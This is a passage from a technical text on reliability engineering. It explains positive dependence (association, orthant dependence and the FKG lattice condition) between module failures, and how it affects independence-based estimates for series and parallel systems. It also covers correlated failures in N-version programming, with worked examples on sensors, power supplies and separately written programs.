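Esary and colleagues take this step from Chebyshev's inequality for similarly ordered sequences. If two lists of numbers both rise, the average of their products is at least the product of their averages. The inequality also applies to several variables that always rise and fall together, such as the states of modules that fail on exactly the same demands.

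*If two associated sets are independent of each other, their union is associated.* Call the two sets $A$ and $B$, and let $f$ and $g$ be non-decreasing functions of all the variables. The covariance splits into an average of what remains once $A$ is known, and a part that comes from $A$ itself:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f,g) = E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(f,g \mid A)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(E[f \mid A],\, E[g \mid A]\big)$$

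In the first term, fixing $A$ does not change the distribution of $B$, because the two are independent, so $B$ is still associated. With $A$ fixed, $f$ and $g$ are non-decreasing functions of $B$ alone, so their covariance is non-negative at every value of $A$, and so is its average. In the second term, $E[f \mid A]$ averages $f$ over the same distribution of $B$ whatever the value of $A$, so raising a variable in $A$ cannot lower the average. The same holds for $E[g \mid A]$. Both conditional averages are therefore non-decreasing functions of $A$, and because $A$ is associated, the second term is non-negative too.

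*Non-decreasing functions of associated variables are associated.* If $S_1, \dots, S_m$ are non-decreasing functions of $T_1, \dots, T_n$, then any non-decreasing function of the $S$'s is also a non-decreasing function of the $T$'s. The $S$'s are therefore associated, by the definition applied to the $T$'s.

*Failure indicators are associated if and only if the success indicators are.* The success indicator of module $i$ is $1 - X_i$. Subtracting any two non-decreasing binary functions of the success indicators from 1 gives two non-decreasing functions of the failure indicators with the same covariance. An engineer can therefore use either failures or successes, whichever is easier.

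Independent variables are always associated, because a single variable is associated by itself and adding an independent variable to an associated set leaves the set associated. Association therefore includes independence as a limiting case.

### The two product inequalities

Let the failure indicators $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be associated, with $p_i = E[X_i]$. All the modules fail together exactly when the product $X_1 X_2 \cdots X_n$ equals 1. Both $X_1$ and the product of the remaining indicators are non-decreasing functions, so their covariance is non-negative:

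$$E[X_1 X_2 \cdots X_n] \ge p_1\, E[X_2 \cdots X_n]$$

The indicators $X_2, \dots, X_n$ form a subset of an associated set, so the same step applies again and gives $E[X_2 \cdots X_n] \ge p_2\,E[X_3 \cdots X_n]$. After $n-1$ steps only single indicators remain:

$$P(\text{all fail}) \ge p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$$

The success indicators are associated too. Repeating the argument with them gives

$$P(\text{all work}) \ge (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

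By the first inequality, the independence product for a parallel system is anti-conservative, or at best exact. By the second, the product for a series system is conservative. Huseby and Dahl reach the same conclusions. The derivation holds for any group of modules, so association implies both halves of positive orthant dependence. These halves are separate conditions, as laws A and B illustrate.

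Orthant dependence alone is enough for the two products. Bhattacharjee, Nanda and Patra (2025), in *Use of stochastic orders and statistical dependence in error analysis*, work with component lifetimes, with survival past a time $t$ replacing success on a demand. They determine the sign of the error in a series system from the joint probability that all the components survive past $t$, and in a parallel system from the joint probability that none does. Association is useful because an engineer can often prove it from a description of the hardware, whereas checking the orthant inequalities directly requires joint probabilities that the engineer does not know.

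The induction also yields the size of the error. For three modules with success indicators $Y_i = 1 - X_i$, keeping the covariance at each step instead of dropping it gives

$$P(\text{all work}) - \prod_{i=1}^{3} (1-p_i) = \mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2Y_3) + (1-p_1)\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_2,Y_3)$$

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove the general formula for a chain of any length, under any dependence. Association guarantees that none of the formula's terms is negative.

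### Independent causes that harm every module

The closure properties combine into a recipe that needs no failure data. List the causes that can make modules fail, and write $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$ for their values on a demand. Suppose the causes are independent of one another and each failure indicator is a non-decreasing function of them:

$$X_i = \phi_i(Z_1, \dots, Z_m)$$

If module failures are non-decreasing functions of independent causes, the failures are associated. Each cause is associated by itself, the independent causes are associated together, and non-decreasing functions of associated variables are associated. *Aggregation of Dependent Risks in Mixtures of Exponential Distributions and Extensions* (2017) credits this result to Esary, Proschan and Walkup's 1967 paper and applies it to a model of dependent risks in one line.

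Consider three modules on one circuit board. They share a power supply and a clock, the circuit that times their computations. Let $S$ equal 1 if the supply drops out during a demand, let $C$ equal 1 if the clock stops, and let $A_i$ equal 1 if module $i$ has a fault of its own. A module fails if any of these things happens:

$$X_i = \max(S, C, A_i)$$

The maximum is nondecreasing in each of its arguments, so if the supply, the clock and the three private faults are independent, the three module failures are associated and both product inequalities hold. If one module had its own clock, its indicator would not depend on $C$, and the same argument would apply.

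Some numbers show what this means for the two arrangements. Let the supply fail on 0.02% of demands and the clock on 0.01%, and let each module have a private fault on 0.1%. Each module then has a marginal failure probability of about 0.0013. In ten million demands one would expect:

| | Assuming independence | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Failures if all three modules are needed | about 38,940 | about 32,961 |
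| Failures if the modules back each other up | about 0.02 | about 3,000 |

The series estimate is 18% too high. The parallel estimate is too low by a factor of about 137,000, because nearly all failures of the redundant system come from the supply or the clock, and private faults in all three modules coincide only about once in a billion demands.

The formula for the size of the error accounts for the series gap. Its two terms are each about 0.0003, roughly the probability that the supply or the clock fails. The independence calculation in effect gives every module its own supply and clock, so it counts each shared failure about three times instead of once. Each step of the induction removes one of the extra counts.

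An engineer could determine the direction of both errors from the wiring diagram alone. Revised estimates for the supply or the clock would change the size of the errors but not their direction.

The causes can also vary by degree. $S$ could measure how far the voltage sags and $C$ how far the clock drifts, with each module failing when some combination of the two exceeds its tolerance. The argument holds even if the tolerances are unknown, as long as more sag or more drift never prevents a module from failing.

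Many causes only change the probability of failure. A sag in the supply voltage, for example, may make a module crash on some demands but not on others. To model this, we can give each module an extra private cause, a random number $U_i$ that is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of everything else. The module fails when $U_i$ exceeds one minus its failure probability at the current voltage. It then fails with the right probability, and its failure indicator is non-decreasing in both the sag and $U_i$. Esary and colleagues use a similar device to generate the states of a repairable component at successive times.

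The private numbers must be independent, so this version assumes that the modules fail independently once the shared causes are known. Ahmed and colleagues prove a theorem that weakens this assumption, so that the failures, given the causes, need only have the upper half of orthant dependence. The causes must be associated, and worse values of them must never make any module's failure less likely. The theorem establishes only the upper half of orthant dependence for the failures overall, rather than association, but this is enough for the product inequality for a parallel system.

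Heat may make both the supply and the clock unreliable, which makes $S$ and $C$ dependent. The argument still holds if we add heat to the list of causes, provided that $S$ and $C$ are non-decreasing functions of heat and of their own independent defects. More generally, the causes need not be independent, only associated with one another, and the FKG lattice condition can establish this for some joint distributions.

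### When a cause helps one module and harms another

The requirement that every module respond to a cause in the same direction is much harder to work around. Darkness hinders the ordinary camera of the previous section and helps the thermal one, so the ordinary camera's failure indicator is non-decreasing in darkness and the thermal camera's is non-increasing. Measuring brightness instead of darkness reverses both directions, so they remain opposite.

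Recoding the cause sometimes makes the failure indicators monotone. Suppose the supply should deliver 5 volts, one module fails below 4.5 or above 5.5, and another fails below 4.0 or above 6.0. Neither indicator is monotone in the voltage, but both are non-decreasing in a severity grade that is 0 between 4.5 and 5.5 volts, 1 outside that range but still between 4.0 and 6.0, and 2 beyond that. This works because every voltage that makes the sturdier module fail also makes the more sensitive one fail. If one module failed only at low voltage and the other only at high voltage, both indicators could not be non-decreasing in the same grade.

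Without the common direction, the theorem no longer applies, but the failures may still be positively dependent. The two cameras each fail with probability 0.01 and never on the same demand, so their covariance is −0.0001. Now let them share a processor that fails with probability $r$, independently of the light, and takes both cameras down with it. The probability that both fail is $r$, and each camera's marginal failure probability rises to $0.01 + 0.99r$. The covariance is

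$$r - (0.01 + 0.99r)^2$$

which changes sign when $r$ is about 0.000102. If the processor fails more than about once in 9,800 demands, the failures are positively dependent in spite of the opposite effects of light.

The engineer needs data to decide whether the processor fails that often. A diagram can support a statement about signs, but when a cause has opposing effects, the engineer has to estimate their sizes. When failures are rare, a negative covariance is always tiny, so a fairly small shared cause can outweigh it.

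### Orthant dependence without association

Association is strictly stronger than orthant dependence. Esary and colleagues give an example with two variables of three values each. Let the variables be the performance of the camera and the lidar, graded as on time, late, or no report at all. In 64 encounters the combinations occur as follows:

| | Lidar on time | Lidar late | Lidar gives no report |
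|---|---|---|---|
| **Camera on time** | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| **Camera late** | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| **Camera gives no report** | 8 | 0 | 15 |

The two channels fail together more often than independence predicts, whichever grade counts as a failure for each. They are closest to independent when the camera fails by being late or worse and the lidar fails only by giving no report. In that case, the probability that both fail is 0.234, and the product of their separate failure probabilities is 0.230.

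Worse performance by either channel can only make the events "at least one channel gives no report" and "neither channel is on time" more likely. Their probabilities are 31/64 and 33/64, so if they were independent, both would occur with probability 0.250. Both actually occur only when neither channel reports, which has probability 0.234. Their covariance is therefore negative, so the two grades are not associated.

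The table also shows how an engineer might notice the problem. When the camera is late or worse, the lidar is late or worse in 33 of 41 cases (80%). When the camera gives no report, the figure falls to 15 of 23 (65%), so the lidar is more likely to be on time when the camera does worse. Esary and Proschan prove that two variables that are not associated always show such a reversal, in which the probability that one exceeds some threshold falls as the threshold exceeded by the other rises.

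For on-or-off failures, the two properties can differ only when there are at least three modules. Suppose three modules are interchangeable, and on a given demand none fails with probability 0.26, exactly one with 0.12, exactly two with 0.48 and all three with 0.14. Each module then fails with probability 0.5, and each pair fails together with probability 0.30. Both halves of orthant dependence hold, because 0.30 is above the 0.25 expected under independence for every pair, and the probabilities that all three fail (0.14) and that none fails (0.26) are both above the 0.125 expected under independence. Yet once two particular modules have failed, the third fails with probability 0.14/0.30, or about 0.47, which is below its usual 0.5.

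This matters when modules form blocks. Suppose module 1 is essential and modules 2 and 3 back each other up, so that the system fails if module 1 fails or if the other two both fail. An engineer measures the redundant pair as a unit, finds a failure probability of 0.30, and treats the pair and module 1 as two independent parts in series, which gives a system failure probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.65. The true probability is 0.5 + 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.66, so the series product understates the risk even though every group of modules satisfies both orthant inequalities. This could not happen if the failure indicators were associated, because the failure of module 1 and the failure of the pair are both non-decreasing functions of those indicators. The error is small when failures are rare, as it is for any series product.

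The proof of the product inequalities only compares a module with a group that does not contain it. *Weak association*, a property listed by Tu (2018) in *On the association and other forms of positive dependence for Feller processes*, covers such comparisons because it requires non-negative covariance only between non-decreasing functions of disjoint groups of variables. It does not imply full association, even for on-or-off variables. Weininger showed this with a counterexample in *Positive correlation for increasing events with disjoint dependencies*, answering a question from the probabilist Robin Pemantle. Weak association is enough for pure series and parallel systems and for blocks with no module in common. Its definition does not cover blocks that share modules. The minimal cut bound has to allow for such blocks, and Esary and colleagues prove it from full association.

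## The FKG inequality as a test for positive dependence

Module failures are associated if they are non-decreasing functions of associated causes. Independent causes are always associated. Independence is a reasonable assumption for the power supply and the clock on a circuit board, but not for the conditions in which a vehicle drives. Traffic, for example, gets heavier in the rain and lighter after dark. An engineer who lists rain, darkness and heavy traffic as causes therefore needs another way to show that they are associated. The *FKG lattice condition*, a test on a table of joint probabilities, sometimes shows this.

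### From independent links to dependent causes

The test comes from percolation theory. In *A lower bound for the critical probability in a certain percolation process* (1960), Harris asked when the active links in an infinite square grid form an infinite connected cluster, if each link is active independently with probability $p$. The argument relied on the fact that finding one active path never makes another less likely. In its general form, *Harris's inequality* states that any two non-decreasing functions of independent variables have non-negative covariance. The lecture notes *Correlation Inequalities* prove this by induction and point out that the variables need not have the same distribution.

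This is the same statement as Esary and colleagues' later theorem that independent variables are associated, although *T. E. Harris' contributions to interacting particle systems and percolation* (Liggett, 2011) notes that Harris proved it only for the events he needed for the percolation problem. Reliability theorists and physicists then worked on the subject almost separately. According to *Asymptotic independence and limit theorems for positively and negatively dependent random variables* (Newman, 1984), physicists usually say that variables "satisfy the FKG inequalities" where reliability theorists call them associated. Some authors reserve the physicists' phrase for the stronger lattice condition, so readers have to check which property the phrase refers to in a given paper.

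Fortuin, Kasteleyn and Ginibre (1971), in *Correlation Inequalities on Some Partially Ordered Sets*, whose initials give the condition its name, removed the need for independence. Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability of the outcome $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. For two outcomes $x$ and $y$, let $x \vee y$ take the larger value in each coordinate and $x \wedge y$ the smaller. The lattice condition is

$$\mu(x \vee y)\,\mu(x \wedge y) \ge \mu(x)\,\mu(y) \quad \text{for all } x, y$$

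If the FKG lattice condition holds, any two non-decreasing functions of the variables have non-negative covariance. This conclusion is the *FKG inequality*, and it means that the variables are associated.

If $x$ is "rain but light traffic" and $y$ is "heavy traffic but no rain", then $x \vee y$ is "rain and heavy traffic" and $x \wedge y$ is "neither". Independent variables satisfy the condition with equality, because both sides are then products of the same single-variable probabilities.

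### Why the condition is enough

Oveis Gharan (2025), in *Negative Correlation and Applications*, derives the FKG inequality from the *four functions theorem* of Ahlswede and Daykin. The theorem concerns four non-negative functions $\alpha, \beta, \gamma, \delta$ of the outcome. If

$$\alpha(x)\,\beta(y) \le \gamma(x \vee y)\,\delta(x \wedge y) \quad \text{for all } x, y$$

then the same inequality holds for their sums over all outcomes: $\sum\alpha \sum\beta \le \sum\gamma \sum\delta$.

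Let $f$ and $g$ be non-decreasing. Adding a constant to either leaves their covariance unchanged, so we can assume that both are non-negative. Now take $\alpha = \mu f$, $\beta = \mu g$, $\gamma = \mu f g$ and $\delta = \mu$. The theorem's hypothesis holds because

$$\mu(x)f(x)\,\mu(y)g(y) \;\le\; \mu(x \vee y)\,\mu(x \wedge y)\,f(x)g(y) \;\le\; \mu(x \vee y)\,f(x \vee y)\,g(x \vee y)\,\mu(x \wedge y)$$

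The first step is the lattice condition. The second holds because $x \vee y$ is at least as large as both $x$ and $y$ in every coordinate. The four sums are $E[f]$, $E[g]$, $E[fg]$ and 1, so $E[f]E[g] \le E[fg]$.

For a single variable with values 0 and 1, the four functions theorem follows from a little algebra. Let $a = \alpha_0\beta_1$, $b = \alpha_1\beta_0$, $P = \gamma_1\delta_0$ and $Q = \gamma_0\delta_1$. The hypothesis gives $a \le P$ and $b \le P$, and also $\alpha_0\beta_0 \le \gamma_0\delta_0$ and $\alpha_1\beta_1 \le \gamma_1\delta_1$. Multiplying the last two gives $ab \le PQ$. Since $(P-a)(P-b) \ge 0$, we have $a + b \le P + ab/P \le P + Q$ (if $P$ is zero, so are $a$ and $b$). Adding the inequalities for $\alpha_0\beta_0$ and $\alpha_1\beta_1$ completes the proof. With more variables, one sums out one variable at a time, and the single-variable case shows that the hypothesis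 still holds after each summation. The theory file *Negative_Association_FKG_Inequality* contains a computer-checked proof.

### Checking rain and heavy traffic

Suppose a fleet's records give these joint probabilities:

| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| **Dry** | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| **Rain** | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Only the pair "rain but light traffic" and "heavy traffic but no rain" needs checking. In every other pair, one outcome is at least as large as the other in both coordinates, so the two sides of the condition are identical. The table satisfies the condition because 0.08 × 0.58 = 0.0464 is at least 0.12 × 0.22 = 0.0264. Molnar notes that the lattice condition for a two-by-two table is always this single inequality. The same cross-multiplication tests whether two failures are associated, so the condition adds to that test only when there are more variables or more grades.

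Now add a third cause, dirt on the sensor covers, which both rain and the spray from other vehicles make more likely. In 1,000 encounters the fleet records:

| | Covers clean | Covers dirty |
|---|---|---|
| **Dry, light traffic** | 551 | 29 |
| **Dry, heavy traffic** | 198 | 22 |
| **Rain, light traffic** | 90 | 30 |
| **Rain, heavy traffic** | 40 | 40 |

Fallat, Lauritzen and colleagues (2015), in *Total positivity in Markov structures*, list nine inequalities that three on-or-off variables must satisfy. If every outcome has positive probability, six of them imply the other three. These six compare two variables at a time while the third stays fixed:

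| Pair compared | Third variable | Both present × neither present | Only one × only the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, traffic | Clean | 40 × 551 = 22,040 | 90 × 198 = 17,820 |
| Rain, traffic | Dirty | 40 × 29 = 1,160 | 30 × 22 = 660 |
| Rain, dirt | Light traffic | 30 × 551 = 16,530 | 90 × 29 = 2,610 |
| Rain, dirt | Heavy traffic | 40 × 198 = 7,920 | 40 × 22 = 880 |
| Traffic, dirt | Dry | 22 × 551 = 12,122 | 198 × 29 = 5,742 |
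| Traffic, dirt | Rain | 40 × 90 = 3,600 | 40 × 30 = 1,200 |

The third column is larger in every row, so the three causes are associated. For $n$ causes, the test requires $\binom{n}{2}2^{n-2}$ comparisons, or 80 for five causes. Checking association directly for five causes would mean comparing nearly 29 million pairs of non-decreasing functions.

This shortcut can mislead when some cells are empty. Suppose cause 1 occurs alone on half of all demands, and causes 2 and 3 occur together on the other half. All six comparisons hold because both sides are zero, but the full condition fails because the outcomes "all three" and "none" have probability zero. Records of rare conditions often have empty cells, and an engineer who finds one should check all nine inequalities.

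Van den Berg, Häggström and Kahn explain in *Some Conditional Correlation Inequalities for Percolation and Related Processes* that the condition also means the conditional probability of each variable being 1 rises with the values of the others. In the fleet's records, covers are dirty in 5% of encounters in dry weather and light traffic, 10% in dry weather and heavy traffic, 25% in rain and light traffic, and 50% in rain and heavy traffic. *New critical exponent inequalities for percolation and the random cluster model* (2019) states that, for tables without empty cells, the condition holds exactly when this probability rises with the known values of the others, whether all of them are known or only some.

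How common each cause is by itself does not affect whether the condition holds. Fortuin and colleagues developed the theorem partly for models of magnets, where the condition restricts how atoms influence one another but not the external magnetic field at each atom. If the test team drove in rain ten times as often, both products in each row of the comparison would grow by the same factor, and the result would not change. The team can therefore oversample bad weather without biasing the check, as long as it selects on one cause at a time and not on combinations.

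Sometimes an engineer can argue for the condition without a table. According to Fallat and colleagues, it holds if a single hidden factor, such as how stormy the day is, makes every variable more likely and the variables are independent once that factor is known. The factor and the variables together satisfy the condition, and Karlin and Rinott (1980), in *Classes of orderings of measures and related correlation inequalities*, show that it still holds when one drops a variable from the distribution, in this case the storminess.

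Without some such structure the condition is very demanding. Fallat and colleagues drew 100,000 joint distributions of three on-or-off variables at random, and only 2,195 passed. With four variables none did. Real data come closer to meeting the condition. In a German study of pregnant women, counts of three symptoms (water retention, protein in the urine and high blood pressure) pass all nine inequalities, and Fallat and colleagues suggest that a single unobserved cause may be responsible. In a Polish study of cancer of the larynx with five variables, 21 of the 80 comparisons fail in the raw counts, but a model that fits the data well passes all 80. With only 493 people spread over 32 cells, sampling noise could easily account for the failures, so a few failed comparisons in sparse data are weak evidence against the condition.

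### Darkness and sun glare

Some causes exclude each other, as darkness and sun glare do. Suppose 30% of encounters happen in the dark, 5% in sun glare, and the remaining 65% in neither. The condition would require 0 × 0.65 to be at least 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015, so it fails. For two on-or-off variables, failing the condition also means that they are not associated, and here their covariance is −0.015.

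*Generalized Fréchet Bounds for Cell Entries in Multidimensional Contingency Tables* (2017) notes that the property depends on how one labels the states. If we replace "glare" with "no glare", darkness and the new variable are both 1 in 30% of encounters and both 0 in 5%. No encounter has both darkness and glare, so the condition becomes 0.30 × 0.05 ≥ 0 × 0.65, which holds.

After the reversal, every module's failure must be non-decreasing in darkness and in the absence of glare, so glare must never make a module more likely to fail. That might be true of a sensor that points away from the sun, but a forward-facing camera usually has trouble with both darkness and glare.

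Reversal may not help with the three causes listed at the start of this section. Suppose traffic is heavier in rain and lighter in the dark, and rain is slightly more common at night. Then one pair, traffic and darkness, is negatively dependent. Reversing a cause changes the sign of its covariance with each of the other two, so the number of negative pairs stays odd and cannot reach zero.

Failures can still be positively dependent when their causes are not. Consider two forward-facing cameras that fail independently of each other once the light is known:

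| | Neither (65%) | Dark (30%) | Glare (5%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera A fails | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| Camera B fails | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.013 |

Neither reversing a variable nor combining the conditions into one severity grade helps here, because glare is worse for camera A and darkness is worse for camera B. But the probability that both fail is 0.30 × 0.02 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.00034, which is 2.4 times the 0.000143 expected under independence. Both cameras are reliable in good light, and this outweighs the difference in which kind of bad light is worse for each.

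### Associated failures that violate the condition

The lattice condition can fail even when every cause is independent and harms every module. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent bits, each 0 or 1 with probability one half, and let $X_3$ equal 1 if at least one of them is 1. The third module might be a planner that needs data from two sources and fails if either does. All three indicators are non-decreasing functions of the independent variables $X_1$ and $X_2$, so they are associated.

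If we write the three values in order, the possible outcomes are 000, 101, 011 and 111, each with probability 1/4. The coordinate-by-coordinate maximum of 101 and 011 is 111, and their minimum is 001, which has probability 0 because the planner never fails alone. The condition therefore fails, because it requires 1/4 × 0 to be at least 1/4 × 1/4.

Fallat and colleagues prove that if the lattice condition holds for a set of variables, it still holds for the rest once some are known. Association does not have this property, which is why the example works. Once we know that the planner has failed, source 2 has failed with probability 2/3. If we then learn that source 1 has failed, the probability for source 2 falls to 1/2, because source 1's failure already explains the planner's. The drop is much steeper for rare failures. If each source fails once in 10,000 demands, the probability falls from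 about one half to one in 10,000. Any module that depends on two others in this way is likely to violate the lattice condition, so the condition is a better test for the causes of failure than for the failures themselves.

Liggett gives a similar example from outside engineering, a model of an infection that spreads between neighbouring sites. In the model's long-run state, the infected sites are associated but do not satisfy the lattice condition.

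A failed check therefore does not refute positive dependence. Fortuin and colleagues describe their own condition as "by no means necessary" and give an exact test for three on-or-off variables. Three indicators are associated if and only if nine covariances are non-negative:

- each of the three pairs of indicators;
- each indicator with the event that at least one of the other two equals 1;
- each indicator with the event that both of the other two equal 1.

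The planner and its two sources pass. Three of the nine covariances are zero and the rest are positive, the smallest being 1/16.

For any number of modules, Fortuin and colleagues also give a second sufficient condition, which ignores the pattern of partial failures. In a slightly simplified form, the failures are associated if

$$2\,P(\text{all fail})\,P(\text{none fails}) \ge P(\text{some fail but not all})^2$$

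Suppose partial failures occur on one demand in 1,000. The inequality then holds if all the modules fail together at least about once in two million demands, even if the partial failures coincide as rarely as possible. An engineer who knows that a shared power supply drops out once in a million demands, causing all modules to fail, could use this condition without studying how the modules interact, but would still need an upper limit on how often partial failures occur.

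### Causes measured on a scale

Rain intensity and traffic density are continuous, and for such variables the joint density $f$ takes the place of the probabilities:

$$f(x \vee y)\,f(x \wedge y) \ge f(x)\,f(y)$$

Statisticians describe a density with this property as *log-supermodular* or *multivariate totally positive of order 2*, abbreviated MTP2. For a smooth density that is positive everywhere, Newman gives an equivalent condition on its logarithm:

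$$\frac{\partial^2 \log f}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j} \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } i \ne j$$

The condition again concerns two variables at a time. Newman adds that Sarkar obtained a pairwise version in 1969, two years before Fortuin and colleagues published theirs.

Fallat and colleagues show that the condition still holds after any smooth, strictly increasing change of scale, and after neighbouring values are merged into grades. If rain in millimetres per hour and vehicles per kilometre satisfy it, so do "heavy rain" and "heavy traffic", whatever thresholds the engineer chooses.

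The condition also survives some kinds of measurement error. *The stability of log-supermodularity under convolution* (2025) proves that a log-supermodular density remains so after adding noise that is independent across the variables and has a log-concave density, as normal noise does. If the true rain and traffic satisfy the condition, then so do instrument readings with such errors. That kind of noise therefore cannot explain a clear violation in a large set of readings.

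For jointly normal (Gaussian) variables, association and the lattice condition can both be checked from the signs of matrix entries. Pitt (1982), in *Positively Correlated Normal Variables are Associated*, proved that such variables are associated if and only if all their correlations are non-negative. The lattice condition depends on $K$, the inverse of the covariance matrix. The logarithm of a normal density with mean zero is a constant minus $\tfrac{1}{2}x^{\mathsf T}Kx$, so its mixed second derivative is $-k_{ij}$, and the condition requires every off-diagonal entry of $K$ to be zero or negative. Karlin and Rinott (1983), in *M-Matrices as covariance matrices of multinormal distributions*, also characterise the condition using partial correlations, which measure the dependence between two variables when others are held fixed.

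Suppose rain, traffic and dirt on the covers are normal variables, where dirt has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the others, and rain and traffic have a correlation of 0.1. All the correlations are positive, so the three variables are associated. But the entry of $K$ for rain and traffic is about +0.76, which violates the lattice condition. The partial correlation between rain and traffic, holding dirt fixed, is about −0.41. Among encounters with equally dirty covers, heavier rain goes with lighter traffic, because either is enough to explain the dirt. The planner and its two sources follow the same pattern.

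In a simulation by Fallat and colleagues, 5,004 of 100,000 random correlation matrices for three normal variables satisfied the lattice condition. The number fell to 90 for four variables and zero for five.

An engineer can use Pitt's theorem to establish association from pairwise data. Suppose each module fails when a continuous measure of its performance, such as its delay, exceeds a threshold. If the measures are jointly normal with non-negative correlations, the failures are associated and both product inequalities hold.

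All of this depends on the measures being jointly normal. Laws A and B, the two earlier distributions, agree on every single module and every pair, and a normal model whose underlying measures have a correlation of about 0.125 can fit the same records. Under this model, all three modules fail with probability 0.155 and at least one fails with probability 0.845, so the independence products understate the first probability and overstate the second, as expected. Under each of laws A and B, one product errs in the opposite direction, and the records cannot determine which of the three models is right.

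## Why redundant channels fail on the same inputs

Redundant channels can fail together because they share software, as well as because they share a power supply. Two channels running identical copies of a program have the same faults and fail on the same demands, so copying gives no protection against mistakes in the code. Some engineers therefore have separate teams write different versions from one specification, a method known as *N-version programming*. The versions run side by side, and the system either acts when any of them signals or follows the majority.

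Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, and teams working separately tend to fail on the same hard ones. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that, for this reason, the teams' versions do not fail independently even if the teams never influence each other. Early supporters of the method had concluded that the versions would fail independently because they expected teams that did not communicate to make unrelated mistakes.

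### The difficulty function

The model contains two random choices. One is the input, a demand drawn with the frequency it has in real operation. The other is the version, which we treat as a random draw from everything that a development process, such as programmers working from a specification or the training of a neural network for a perception channel, might have produced. The *difficulty function* $\theta(x)$ is the probability that such a version fails on input $x$. For programmers, this is the proportion of teams whose program would get $x$ wrong.

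Averaging the difficulty over all inputs gives the marginal failure probability of a version, $p = E[\theta(X)]$. Now let two teams each write a version. On a particular input $x$, each version fails with probability $\theta(x)$, and because the teams worked separately, both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Nobody knows which input will come next, so we average this over the inputs too:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X))$$

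The last step follows from the definition of variance. Because a variance is never negative, the product $p^2$ understates the risk unless every input is equally difficult, in which case it is exact. Dividing the probability that both versions fail by $p$ gives the probability that the second fails when the first has failed, which is $p + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X))/p$. This is higher than $p$ when difficulty varies, because the first failure is evidence that the input is hard.

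Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a small example. In a slightly condensed form, there are five possible inputs and three kinds of program that a team might write:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of demands** | 99% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.45% | 0.05% |
| **Program A (10% of teams)** | works | fails | works | fails | works |
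| **Program B (60% of teams)** | works | works | fails | fails | works |
| **Program C (30% of teams)** | works | works | works | works | fails |
| **Difficulty** | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The average difficulty is 0.0058, so two versions that failed independently would both fail with probability 0.000034. The probability that both fail is instead the average of the squared difficulty, 0.0037, which is about 110 times as high. Most of it comes from inputs 3 and 4, which more than half of all teams get wrong.

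Versions can fail together far more often than independence predicts even when no input is very hard. Eckhardt and Lee consider a case in which no programmer makes a mistake on about 99% of inputs, and between 1% and 10% of programmers make one on each of the rest. A version then fails with probability 0.0002. Two versions both fail with probability 0.000006, about 145 times what independence would predict. The excess depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs, not on how high it is. If 30% of teams failed on each input, their versions would be very unreliable, but they would fail independently.

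Harder inputs make every version more likely to fail, and the versions fail independently once the input is known. The failures of any number of versions from the same process are therefore also associated. Under this model, assuming independence never overstates the failure probability of a parallel system and never understates that of a series system.

These statements describe the average over all pairs of versions that the process might produce. Two particular versions can fail on entirely different inputs, and then their failures are negatively dependent. Eckhardt and Lee compare this with tossing a coin twice and getting heads both times, which doesn't show that the coin is biased. An engineer with only two versions can't work out the variance, because estimating the difficulty of even one input takes many versions. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the pair has to be tested as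 a system.

### Two development methods

Suppose that the two versions come from different development methods, A and B, which might use different programming languages, algorithms or testing regimes. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, give each method its own difficulty function. On input $x$, the two versions fail together with probability $\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)$, and averaging over inputs gives

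$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A p_B + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\theta_A(X),\,\theta_B(X)\big)$$

If the methods are identical, the covariance equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. When the methods differ, the covariance can be negative, and then the pair is more reliable than independence predicts.

The covariance is negative only if inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easier than average for method B. Different causes of failure don't guarantee this. For example, if a missing case in one program and a rounding error in another both matter mainly when three radar points lie almost on a straight line, both difficulty functions are higher for those inputs.

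The methods must also have very few hard inputs in common. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard for method A only and another 2% for method B only. A version fails with probability 0.1 on an input that is hard for its method and never fails on any other. Each method has a marginal failure probability of 0.002, and the two versions never fail together. Now let a further proportion $s$ of inputs be hard for both methods. The joint failure probability is $0.01s$, and the independence product is $0.01(0.02+s)^2$. The joint probability exceeds the product once $s$ is above about 0.0004, or one input in 2,400. An ambiguous sentence in a specification given to both teams could easily produce that many shared hard inputs.

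For exact independence, it is enough that all inputs are equally difficult for one method. The covariance is then zero, however much the difficulty varies for the other method. A program whose rare failures are spread evenly over the inputs would therefore pair well with one whose failures are concentrated.

Even if the covariance is positive, a pair with one version from each method fails at most as often as the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair, because $2\theta_A\theta_B$ is never more than $\theta_A^2 + \theta_B^2$. But if method B is much worse than method A on the same inputs, two A versions are a better choice than the mixed pair.

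Littlewood and Miller describe a development method as a sequence of decisions and show that different decisions are likely to lead to different behaviour. Manufacturers have disagreed about whether the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus deliberately used different development methods for the A320's flight control software. Boeing decided against software diversity for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements.

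### Twenty-seven student programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported an experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 Pascal programs from a single specification. Each program, part of a simple anti-missile system, read up to 100 radar points, evaluated 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

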